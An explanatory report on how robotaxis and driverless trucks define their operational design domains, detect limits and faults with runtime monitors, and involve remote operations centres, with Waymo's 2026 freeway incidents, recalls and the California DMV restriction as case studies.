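# Operational limits of self-driving vehicles and how they are reported to remote operations centres

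## Background: driverless vehicles and the people who support them

A driverless vehicle is a car, van or truck that travels on public roads without a human driver, with or without passengers. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which picks up paying riders inside a fixed area of a city. A few companies also run driverless trucks on highways. An on-board computer system drives each vehicle, and people in offices, sometimes on another continent, help when the system cannot handle a situation alone. The industry calls these offices operations centres.

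The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (May 2026) puts the world's robotaxi fleet at 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities, after it more than doubled in 2025. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in a blog post on 17 February 2026, *Advice, not control*. A recall report that Waymo later filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,791 vehicles with driving systems from before 20 April, which The Next Web (2026) took to be the company's whole US fleet. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) gave a figure of 3,500 on 17 June, with more than 500,000 paid trips a week in 11 cities. Neither source explains the difference, but a recall covers every vehicle with the affected system, whether or not it is carrying riders, so Axios' figure may include only the cars in service. Three of the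 five leading robotaxi companies in Axios' ranking are Chinese.

### What the driving system does, and who takes over from it

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineers' association SAE International. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE 22736 (2021).

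The basic concept in both is the dynamic driving task, which is everything that someone has to do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic, such as steering, accelerating, braking and watching the road. It excludes scheduling the trip and choosing the destination and waypoints, so a person in an office who sends a robotaxi to a different address is not driving it as the standard defines the task. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis.

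J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 means no automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the system does part of the driving, while a human driver does the rest and supervises. From Level 3 upwards, the ADS does all of the driving while it is engaged. A level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, since one car can have several features at different levels. It also describes the role each party is designed to have, regardless of what they do in practice. For example, SAE International says that a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role.

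No automated driving system (ADS) in service can drive everywhere. Manufacturers design each one for an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it can drive. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) lists road type, traffic density, weather and lighting among these conditions. The conditions around the vehicle at a given moment are its current operational domain. If they fall outside the ODD, or part of the vehicle fails, the fallback is for a person to take over the driving, or for a person or the ADS to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving needed to reach that condition, such as pulling onto the shoulder and braking to a halt.

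Levels 3 and 4 differ in who is responsible for the fallback. At Level 3 it is a person in the vehicle, the "fallback-ready user". One ISO/SAE example is a feature that drives in dense freeway traffic and needs a human driver again once the traffic clears. The person does not have to supervise in the meantime but must respond to a request to intervene. Under the standard, the ADS is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after that request. In the J3016 table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, this person also determines whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition. If the person does not respond, the vehicle may do no better than stop in its lane.

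At Level 4, the ADS must reach the minimal risk condition without anyone's help. ISO/SAE gives the example of a complete power failure, after which the system must still bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The levels overlap a little. According to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, the 2021 revision of J3016 allowed for some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to people on board at Level 4. An alert alone therefore doesn't show which level a system is, because the level depends on whether safety relies on someone responding to the alert.

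Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are Level 4 vehicles. If such a vehicle can always stop safely by itself, its safety does not depend on a response from remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, made this argument in a letter to the US senator Edward J. Markey, who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff. If a specialist fails to respond to a truck's request for any reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. However, it cannot continue its delivery while it is stopped. Hans and Walter point out that an automated driving system can often resume driving from such a stop, known as a minimal risk condition, and that remote support exists for the times when it cannot.

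### Watching, advising and driving from a distance

That support takes different forms, and the differences matter a good deal, both legally and commercially. In remote monitoring, as Hans and Walter describe it, a person observes the vehicle's behaviour and diagnostic data in real time. That person can influence the vehicle only indirectly and cannot take over any part of the dynamic driving task.

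The British standards body BSI (2023) adapts the J3016 definition of remote assistance and describes it as the event-driven provision of information or advice by a remote operator. "Event-driven" means that the operator provides it when something has happened, rather than continuously. The definition excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention, and the ADS keeps driving throughout.

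In remote driving, a person at a distance performs the dynamic driving task or the fallback, according to industry guidance reported in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. This person steers, brakes and accelerates through a video link, so needs a steady, fast connection.

Hans and Walter think the industry has favoured remote assistance too readily because it is simpler to build. Their main complaint is that a remote assistant can help only after the ADS has stopped, perhaps in moving traffic, whereas a remote driver could take over before the difficult stretch begins. This is a fair point, though Hans works for Vay Technology, which sells remote driving. Most operators have chosen assistance, and six of the seven companies that Markey questioned said their remote staff do not drive. Tesla wrote that it allows direct control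 as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of autonomous vehicles, considers the contrast between "assistant" and "driver" too simple. His *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* instead lists six roles, each of which can be performed on site or remotely: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. The list usefully includes people who never touch a steering wheel but whose decisions determine where a vehicle goes.

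### Who works in an operations centre

Besides driving, a taxi driver answers riders' questions, talks to the police after a crash and notices when the back seat needs cleaning. In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) studied what happens to this work in robotaxi services. According to Salvador's (2026) account of the study, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, some tasks are spread over several roles, others merge into one new or larger job, and the automated system creates further jobs.

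Published information about operations centres is limited. One of the more detailed descriptions is in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation MITRE. It draws on two operations centres and on its contributors' experience at others. According to the report, many centres grew piecemeal out of test facilities where one person looked after one vehicle.

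Remote agents answer assistance requests, which are messages from a vehicle containing a question or a request for permission. Companies have different names for these agents (Zoox calls them "TeleGuidance tacticians" and Aurora calls them "remote assistance specialists"), but the work is similar. An agent receives the request at a workstation and sends back an answer. According to Zoox's letter to Markey, its agents' screens show what the ADS perceives and what it intends to do next. Waymo's agents work from a common pool rather than watching particular vehicles, and each request goes to a free agent with the right training. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, roughly half of them in the Philippines.

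Waymo sends harder cases to its Event Response Team, which is made up of its most senior agents and based entirely in the United States. The team responds to collisions, deals with the police and the rider, arranges towing and collects the data that regulators require.

Rider support staff look after the people inside the car. They talk to passengers over a voice link that either side can open, change destinations, ask people to put on seatbelts and respond to medical emergencies. At some companies they also speak to firefighters or police officers outside the car. Rider support is not always strictly separate from remote assistance. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a remote assistance worker at the Chinese company Pony.ai who checked that several cars had stopped safely after pulling over, and telephoned the passengers still inside.

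Other staff watch the whole fleet on dashboards that collect data from every vehicle. An operations centre can also mark an area on the map that all vehicles should avoid, for example around a fire or a parade.

In the ISO/SAE standard, dispatching a vehicle means placing it in driverless service by engaging its ADS, not sending it to an address as a taxi dispatcher would. In the standard's example, the dispatcher first verifies that the vehicle is ready to operate. Software may do much of this for many vehicles at once.

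Finally, field staff work in the city where the vehicles drive. Rudin and colleagues stress that remote centres complement local teams rather than replace them, because recovery, repairs and dealings with local authorities all need somebody on the spot.

### A blocked lane, from start to finish

Suppose a robotaxi turns into a city street where a delivery van is double-parked in its lane. The only way round the van is to cross the centre line. Rudin and colleagues also use a double-parked vehicle as an example. The steps below follow their account and the letter to Markey from Motional, a robotaxi company with its operations centre in Las Vegas.

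The ADS detects that the lane is blocked and that it has no clear way to proceed. Motional's *Smart Choices* describes the trigger as uncertainty about how to get through a situation safely and legally. The vehicle comes to a controlled stop and sends an assistance request with images from its outside cameras, other sensor data and a proposed plan, in this case a path around the van.

An agent opens the request and has to work out within a few moments what is happening on a street they may never have seen, such as whether the van is about to leave or whether anyone is stepping out from behind it. The agent can approve the proposed path or suggest another. Meanwhile, someone at the centre may tell the passenger why the car has stopped.

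When the answer reaches the car, the ADS compares it with what its sensors register at that moment. The car drives round the van if the path is clear and waits if something is in the way. A video cited in Waymo's letter shows one of the company's cars delaying a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. According to the same letter, advice arrives within seconds of a request on average. If advice does not solve the problem, a Motional vehicle stays stopped and the company may send field staff.

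Waymo reports that in the vast majority of cases the ADS resolves the issue behind a request before an agent replies, as it might here if the van drove off.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how common such a case is. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* records that all seven companies declined to disclose how often their vehicles receive human help. Motional does report that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. The drop is encouraging for blocked lanes, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen over the same period, so these shares don't show how often vehicles needed help.

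The same sequence can fail when the remote agent gives a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agent in Michigan answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stayed still until the answer came, then drove past the bus. Several human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

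This is hard to reconcile with the idea that remote assistance only keeps trips moving. Rudin and colleagues recommend that companies treat it as safety-critical until they have enough evidence that it introduces no safety risks, which seems a sensible default after Austin. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman also worries that a vehicle may not ask for help when it should, perhaps because frequent requests make a company's efficiency figures look worse. In slides from the same year, Koopman (2026) explains that remote help works only if the system detects the unusual case, reduces the risk and calls for help over a reliable link, and a skilled agent is free to respond and understands the situation. If the detection fails, staff in the operations centre may never learn of the case.

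## What counts as a limit, and who sets it

An automated driving system can detect that it has reached a limit only if someone has defined its limits. The manufacturer makes many of these decisions long before a trip begins, but a new limit can appear within minutes when a storm arrives or the fire service closes a street. The source of a limit matters to an operations centre because it determines who can lift it. A remote agent can suggest a way round a parked van, but cannot return a robotaxi to a freeway if a regulator has barred it from driving there.

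### Where limits come from

Manufacturers set the design limits, which usually include a map area, the types of road and a top speed. In California, a company must declare them when it applies to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy self-driving vehicles. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to identify these limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), and to certify that its vehicles, by design, cannot drive themselves outside it. The company must also list conditions in which the vehicles cannot drive reliably, such as bad weather, and describe how the automated driving system (ADS) reacts when it meets one. An early example of such limits is in Waymo's 2018 permit to test in California without a safety driver, which covered city streets, rural roads and highways with 65 mph speed limits, by day and by night,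 according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018).

Rain, fog, flooding and roadworks are environmental limits. The manufacturer decides how much rain is too much for the vehicle, but cannot control when that much falls. Roadworks can be harder to plan for than weather because a crew may close a lane that was open an hour earlier.

Other limits apply to a single vehicle. A dirty camera, a failed sensor or a low battery can take one car out of service while identical cars on the same street keep driving.

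An operator can set stricter limits than the design requires. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. An operator may also serve a smaller area than its permit allows. In November 2025, the DMV approved an area covering the whole San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, but Waymo had given no date for starting service in the newly approved parts, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

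Finally, authorities set limits too. Some apply to every operator. California, for example, bans heavy driverless trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots and distribution centres. Other limits last a few hours. Since July 2026, makers of lighter driverless vehicles have had to certify that they will respond to "emergency geofencing" messages, in which an emergency official marks an area on the map. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, and the official decides how long the closure lasts.

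California makes it much easier to tighten limits than to loosen them. A company needs the DMV's approval before it adds a road type or a new area, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, or removes a restricted condition from its permit. For most vehicles, the application also requires 25,000 test miles across the intended ODD. The company can lower the top speed or add a weather restriction without approval, but it needs approval for any change to the permitted days or hours.

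### Writing the ODD as a set of statements

People can disagree about what a limit written in ordinary prose means, for instance about what counts as heavy rain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) replaces the prose with a small amount of mathematics.

Shakeri, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, starts from the operational domain (OD). This consists of the attributes of the physical surroundings in which vehicles move: terrain and infrastructure, environmental phenomena, and traffic. Each attribute Aᵢ has a set Dᵢ of values that it can take. Road type might be "motorway", "regional" or "rural", for example, while the presence of a pedestrian is either true or false. The operational domain is the set of all possible combinations of these values:

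OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The current operational domain (COD) is the one combination in that set that the vehicle's sensors measure at its present time and position. If the only attributes were road type and whether pedestrians are present, a car on an empty motorway would have the COD (motorway, false).

An ODD specification is a finite list of statements. Each one compares an attribute with a value, using a sign such as =, < or ≥, and all of them must hold together. The ODD is the part of the operational domain in which they do. Monitoring the ODD therefore means evaluating the specification with the values measured here and now:

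COD ∈ ODD if and only if Specification(COD) = true

An ODD exit is the moment when the result changes from true to false. According to ISO 34503, as cited by Shakeri, the ADS needs this result to decide whether to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre or ask a human to take over.

Shakeri's own example is a system for motorways without pedestrians, at speeds "up to" 60 km/h. The formal version writes the last condition as speed < 60 km/h, which excludes exactly 60 km/h, though the prose includes it. The slip is harmless in a paper, but it shows how two engineering teams could build different limits from the same sentence.

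To write such statements, engineers need an agreed list of attributes. BSI published one in 2020 as PAS 1883, and ISO 34503 followed in 2023. Both group the attributes under scenery (such as road type and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). Standards vary in their level of detail. Some include the type of asphalt, for example, because it affects handling.

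The two documents are generally known as ODD taxonomies, which Shakeri considers a misnomer. They classify the operational domain, which is common to all vehicles, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and changes with its sensors. A manufacturer can therefore find "rainfall" in the list but has to work out the threshold for its own cars.

A specification will also leave some attributes out. Shakeri suggests a "permissive assumption" for these, which allows them to take any value. If the specification doesn't mention road types, for example, the vehicle may use all of them. This is convenient for the writer but risky on the road. If nobody thought to include smoke, even the thickest smoke counts as inside the ODD, and a vehicle without a smoke detector could not measure it anyway.

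### A worked example with four attributes

Suppose a robotaxi has an ODD specification with four statements. The vehicle, the thresholds and the readings below are all invented.

| Attribute | Statement | Clear evening | Heavy rain | Missing reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | not a freeway | city street: true | city street: true | city street: true |
| Speed | at most 70 km/h | 45 km/h: true | 45 km/h: true | 45 km/h: true |
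| Rainfall | at most 10 mm per hour | 2 mm: true | 14 mm: false | 2 mm: true |
| Visibility | at least 150 m | 2,000 m: true | 900 m: true | no value: unknown |
| **Result** | all four must be true | **inside the ODD** | **outside the ODD** | **undetermined** |

On the clear evening every statement is true, so the car may drive. In heavy rain three of the four are still true, but one false statement is enough to put the car outside its ODD. Slowing down does not help, because the statement about rainfall does not depend on speed. The ADS can always satisfy the speed limit by braking, and can usually stay off freeways by choosing another route, but it can only wait out the rain or leave the area.

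A missing reading is harder to handle, because Shakeri's specification can only be true or false and does not cover an absent value. The permissive assumption does not apply, because it concerns attributes that the specification omits, and this one includes visibility. The manufacturer therefore has to choose a rule. If a missing value counts as false, cars will stop on fine days whenever a sensor drops out, but if it counts as true, they may drive into fog. A compromise would be to rely on the last good reading for a few seconds, or to estimate visibility from another sensor, and then treat the statement as false.

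The gap matters only because the other three statements are true. If 14 mm of rain were falling, the car would be outside its ODD regardless of visibility.

Real measurements are also noisier than those in the table. A rainfall reading of 9.8 mm does not show that rainfall is below a 10 mm limit if the sensor can be wrong by 1 mm. Spray from a passing lorry might push the reading over the limit for two seconds, and it is not obvious that this should end the trip. Shakeri leaves both problems to later work and notes that methods for measuring the COD remain largely unstandardised.

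### An exit, a fault or an unclear scene

A robotaxi may stop because of heavy rain, because a sensor is broken, or because it is waiting for advice. These stops look much alike from the pavement, but they are different problems for the people in the operations centre.

An ODD exit depends on the conditions around the vehicle, but a fault is in the vehicle itself and can happen on a permitted street in perfect weather. California DMV (2025), in draft rules, defined the serious kind of fault as a malfunction in the ADS or another vehicle system that prevents the ADS from driving reliably. In an unclear scene, the conditions satisfy the ODD and the equipment works, but the ADS cannot determine what it is detecting or how to proceed, as when a van may or may not be about to pull away.

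A remote agent can often resolve an unclear scene with a single answer. If rain takes the car outside its ODD, however, the agent cannot remove the problem, and telling the car to continue would put it in conditions it was not designed for. After a fault, the car may be able to continue under a narrower set of conditions, called its restricted operational domain, or it may need a tow truck. A low battery does not fit any of these cases well, because nothing has malfunctioned, but a company can predict it and send the car to charge in time.

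Most cars can drive through shallow standing water, but deep water can disable them. If the ODD specification sets a maximum water depth, the ADS needs a value that a camera image can't supply, because the image shows only the surface. With that value missing, as in the table, the ADS cannot tell whether it is still inside its ODD. Asking a remote agent may not help, because the agent sees the same surface. Sometimes the difficulty is how the car responds after detecting the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed over flooded roads, describes cars that detected a potentially untraversable lane on a faster road and slowed down without stopping.

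**A dark traffic signal.** A signal losing power doesn't change the street, the weather or the vehicle, so the car is still inside its ODD unless the specification requires working signals. In California, the rule is to treat the junction as an all-way stop. The ADS has to establish that the signal really is dark, because a camera that fails to register a red light also shows no light. A second camera could help to distinguish a dark signal from a camera fault. One dark signal is a small problem for an operations centre, but a power cut, like the one during which Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco, can darken many junctions at once.

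On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car reached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), citing the company's recall filing, reports that the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is not a strong source, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the car had followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view.

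Neither account suggests that the car had left its ODD or that a part had failed, and neither mentions an assistance request. The simplest reading is that the ADS did not keep the order to stop in force once the officer was out of sight, and registered no uncertainty about moving. US recall law treats this as a defect. Unlike a fault, which appears in one car when something breaks, a software defect is present in every car with the same version, even those working as built.

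Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, raises the possibility that police will direct a robotaxi onto a highway where it is not allowed to go. Even if the car interpreted the officer's directions correctly, it would leave its ODD by following them. California's rules deal with a similar conflict for heavy trucks. Remote staff must follow directions from first responders, but if a detour conflicts with the truck's height, length or weight limits, the company must make sure that the truck can park legally while someone checks whether it can take the route.

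### Waymo's freeway restrictions in 2026

Waymo's cars lost access to freeways twice in 2026, first by the company's own decision and then by order of the California DMV.

Waymo started driverless freeway service in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix missed ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On 18 May, seven more in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The company's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving. The chronology quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* shows that the committee had restricted freeway driving once before.

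In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the ADS put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the roadworks, or both. If the ADS does not recognise the roadworks, its measured COD is wrong, and even a perfect ODD monitor will find every statement true. If it recognises them but gives more weight to another hazard, the monitor may have worked and the decision afterwards was bad. A software update followed in June, and Waymo returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

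The update did not solve the problem. Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to later recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives that date and reports another incident the next day on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

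California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often so someone can clear the road ahead. A Waymo tried to pass them and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Several officers had to block it with their cars before it stayed back. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

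On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated incursions into construction zones where workers and equipment were present. It also pointed to the traffic break, and noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective measures. Freedom Bunker reports that the order covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, and its service on surface streets continues.

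The restriction has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond not only to construction zones but also to emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The DMV will then decide whether freeway driving can resume.

The California DMV's rules normally require 30 days' written notice before a restriction, but a finding of an imminent hazard allows the DMV to impose one immediately. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must arrange within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV had milder options than closing every freeway, since the same rules also list a smaller daily fleet, shorter hours and a person on board as possible restrictions. But the incidents involved freeway roadworks and a freeway traffic break, so removing freeways from the ODD at least closely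 matched the problem.

The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then announced that it had also withdrawn from freeways in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. According to Potter, it had been offering freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, so Waymo set the limit there itself. Engadget notes that losing freeway access could change robotaxis' routes, ride lengths and cost compared with Uber or Lyft.

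Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November and announced them the next day. Each covers 4,488 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, which Rivers takes to be the whole fleet. Both concern software, so no car has to go to a garage. One deals with intersections under manual traffic control and follows the collision of 8 May. Waymo had already completed the software update for this recall on 6 November.

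The other recall concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, but had no permanent fix when it filed. In the meantime, it keeps the cars off freeways.

Neither the DMV's statement nor Waymo's makes clear whether the cars' ODD ever included closed lanes. If the specification excluded them, the cars left their ODD without detecting it, and Waymo's certification that they could not do so was wrong. Better monitoring would address that failure. If the specification included closed lanes or did not mention them, the cars drove badly inside their ODD and need to drive better around cones.

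The recall also complicates Waymo's return to freeways in California. The DMV's rules let it immediately suspend or restrict a permit because of an open federal recall of an ADS, though any suspension applies only to the recalled vehicles. Even if Waymo satisfied the DMV about the November incidents, the department could still keep the cars off freeways until the recall was closed.

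## How a vehicle detects that it is at or near a limit

During a trip, software called a runtime monitor compares operational limits with the conditions around the vehicle. The monitor can run in the vehicle or on the company's servers. It can fail by missing a limit that the vehicle has crossed, or by raising an alarm when the vehicle could safely have carried on.

Researchers have proposed many such monitors, but robotaxi companies publish little about their own. Some of the clearest measurements come from an experimental landing system for aircraft. For robotaxis, the most useful evidence is in recall filings, which companies write after something has failed.

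### Checking conditions against the ODD

The simplest monitor uses the method described in the previous section. It checks each statement in the operational design domain (ODD) specification against measured values, which need not come from the vehicle's own sensors.

Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that its weather monitoring uses several inputs, including alerts from the US National Weather Service. A company can therefore apply a weather limit to a whole city even if none of its cars has measured rain.

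Engineers can read such rules, verify them and have them certified, but how much the rules add to safety is harder to establish. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested an ODD monitor and two other types of monitor on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They applied the same measures to all three, though the results do not carry over directly to cars.

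The network made an error on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with a permitted approach cone and rejected any image taken from outside it. It caught about 23% of the network's errors (4.6% of the test set), but it also rejected images that the network had got right, which made up another 15.9% of the set.

This trade-off is better than it looks, because an ODD monitor does not try to predict errors. An aircraft outside the cone has left its ODD even if the network still finds the runway, so the 15.9% includes exits that the monitor detected correctly.

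More seriously, the monitor could not check the written ODD's additional requirement of clear daylight and no fog or rain, because the images came with no weather data. When the researchers added artificial fog to the images, the position and angle stayed the same, so the monitor did not detect the fog. A limit on water depth poses the same problem for a car whose cameras show only the surface.

### How a fault shrinks the permitted domain

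A health monitor checks the vehicle's own parts. For example, it might take the data stream from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and output "working" or "failed". The automated driving system (ADS) cannot determine from this result alone where the vehicle may still drive.

In 2018, Colwell and colleagues proposed a way to turn data on a vehicle's health into driving limits. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) summarises the design. Health monitors send their results to a manager, which determines how a fault restricts the ODD. The remaining conditions form the restricted operational domain. A second monitor checks whether the vehicle is within this domain, and a supervisor then selects an operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

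In the set notation used for the ODD, if R(h) is the set of conditions that the vehicle can handle in its present state of health h, then:

Restricted operational domain = ODD ∩ R(h)

The invented robotaxi from the previous section may drive at up to 70 km/h off freeways. Its specification does not mention light, so it may drive by day or night. Suppose its long-range lidar fails and it has to rely more on its cameras. The values below are also invented.

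| Condition | Full ODD | After the lidar failure |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | not a freeway | not a freeway |
| Top speed | 70 km/h | 45 km/h |
| Rainfall | at most 10 mm per hour | at most 2 mm per hour |
| Visibility | at least 150 m | at least 150 m |
| Light | day or night | daylight only |

The lower top speed follows from the distance the car needs to stop. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, this distance is:

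d = vt + v²/2a

With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the car needs about 57 m to stop from 70 km/h. If its remaining sensors can reliably detect obstacles only up to 30 m ahead, it can drive at no more than about 49 km/h to be able to stop in time. A limit of 45 km/h leaves a small margin.

If the lidar fails at 60 km/h on a dry afternoon, the car is still inside its ODD but outside its restricted operational domain. It can return to that domain by slowing to 45 km/h, and then finish the trip. At ten in the evening, slowing down is not enough because the domain's light condition is not met, so the car needs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a safe stop.

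When two faults occur at once, combining the restrictions for each can be unsafe. For example, a lidar failure might restrict the car to daylight because it then depends on its cameras, and a camera failure might restrict it to 20 km/h because it then depends on its lidar. If both fail and the manager combines these restrictions, it will allow the car to drive at 20 km/h in daylight with neither sensor. The correct restricted operational domain is empty, meaning the car should not drive, so engineers have to consider combinations of faults as well as single ones.

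A sensor can also degrade without failing. A camera with a dirty lens still delivers images, so a simple health monitor may not detect the problem. Nolte and colleagues mention a proposal by Koopman and colleagues for vehicles to perform occasional "self-characterization" manoeuvres to show what they can still do. A gentle braking test on a wet road would be one possibility.

Nolte and colleagues note that Colwell's team did not feed the monitoring results into the software that makes ordinary driving decisions, an important step they left to future work. They argue that a vehicle should be able to adapt its driving to its remaining abilities, but may also need a separate fallback, because such decisions can take seconds and a critical fault needs a faster response. Their summary describes the design but gives no measurements, so it does not show how often the manager would choose the right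 restriction.

### The dependability cage

A dependability cage is a set of monitors around a driving system. In the original concept, a "qualitative" monitor checks whether the system's behaviour meets its safety requirements, and a "quantitative" monitor checks whether the engineers tested situations like the current one. If they did not, the cage records the situation as new.

In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues linked a dependability cage to a remote command centre as part of VanAssist, a German research project on parcel delivery. They did not build the quantitative monitor, so their version could not recognise when a situation was new.

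The cage makes two checks. The first uses lidar to look for obstacles in the zone the vehicle needs for braking, which the cage computes from the vehicle's speed and steering angle. This zone grows with speed and bends when the vehicle turns, and a larger zone around it provides a margin. The second check measures how sharp the camera images are and rejects any image below a threshold. If either check fails, the cage triggers an emergency stop.

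The results also go to a remote safety driver, whose screen shows whether the camera data are valid, whether the zone is free and whether the trip is blocked. The driver can choose between full automation, limited automation, driving the vehicle remotely and handing control to someone on board. Only a human can release the emergency brake, so in this design a person has to deal with every false alarm.

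In one of the project's scenarios, the van stops at a point where the road narrows, because an obstacle is inside the zone. The remote driver switches to limited automation, which lowers the speed and shrinks the zone, and the van gets through. Limited automation resembles a restricted operational domain, except that a person chooses the restriction and no part has failed. In another scenario, leaves cover the front camera. The remote driver cannot remove them remotely and asks the postman to do it.

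The team tried parts of the scenario with a model car in a laboratory and then with a full-size vehicle on a track in Braunschweig. They drove the vehicle towards a stationary obstacle at roughly 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the settings until it stopped at least a metre short. After they filtered out stray lidar points, the vehicle completed several laps without an unnecessary stop. They tested the camera check by putting a cloth in front of the lens.

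This shows the idea can work, but gives little evidence of how reliable it is. The paper gives no counts of missed obstacles or false alarms, and leaves moving obstacles to future work. The two checks also cover only a small part of a typical ODD. For example, a flooded street could leave the zone free of lidar points and the camera image sharp.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Neural networks tend to perform worse on inputs that differ from the examples they learned from. An out-of-distribution monitor compares an input, such as a camera image, with the training data and accepts or rejects it.

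Dario and colleagues built a simple monitor for their landing system. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of visible edges and entropy, which is roughly how varied the pixels are. The researchers worked out how these four properties were distributed in the training images and set cut-offs near the extremes. The monitor rejects an image if any property falls outside its cut-offs.

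On the ordinary test images, the monitor performed much like the ODD monitor. It caught about 20% of the network's errors but needlessly rejected 15.0% of the test images. It rejected far more of the images that the researchers had altered. In the heaviest artificial fog, the network made errors on 29.3% of images, and the monitor caught nearly all of them. However, it also rejected images on which the network had been correct, which made up 66.6% of all the foggy images. With the strongest noise, it rejected every image and so missed no errors.

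The team's third monitor examined values inside the network for signs of an error. On ordinary images, it caught nearly as many errors as the other two and needlessly rejected the fewest images, 6.6% of the test set. In the heaviest fog, however, it caught only about a quarter of the errors, far fewer than the out-of-distribution monitor. Together, the three monitors caught roughly half of the network's errors on ordinary images but needlessly rejected 31.1% of images. Dario and colleagues conclude that these rejections make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

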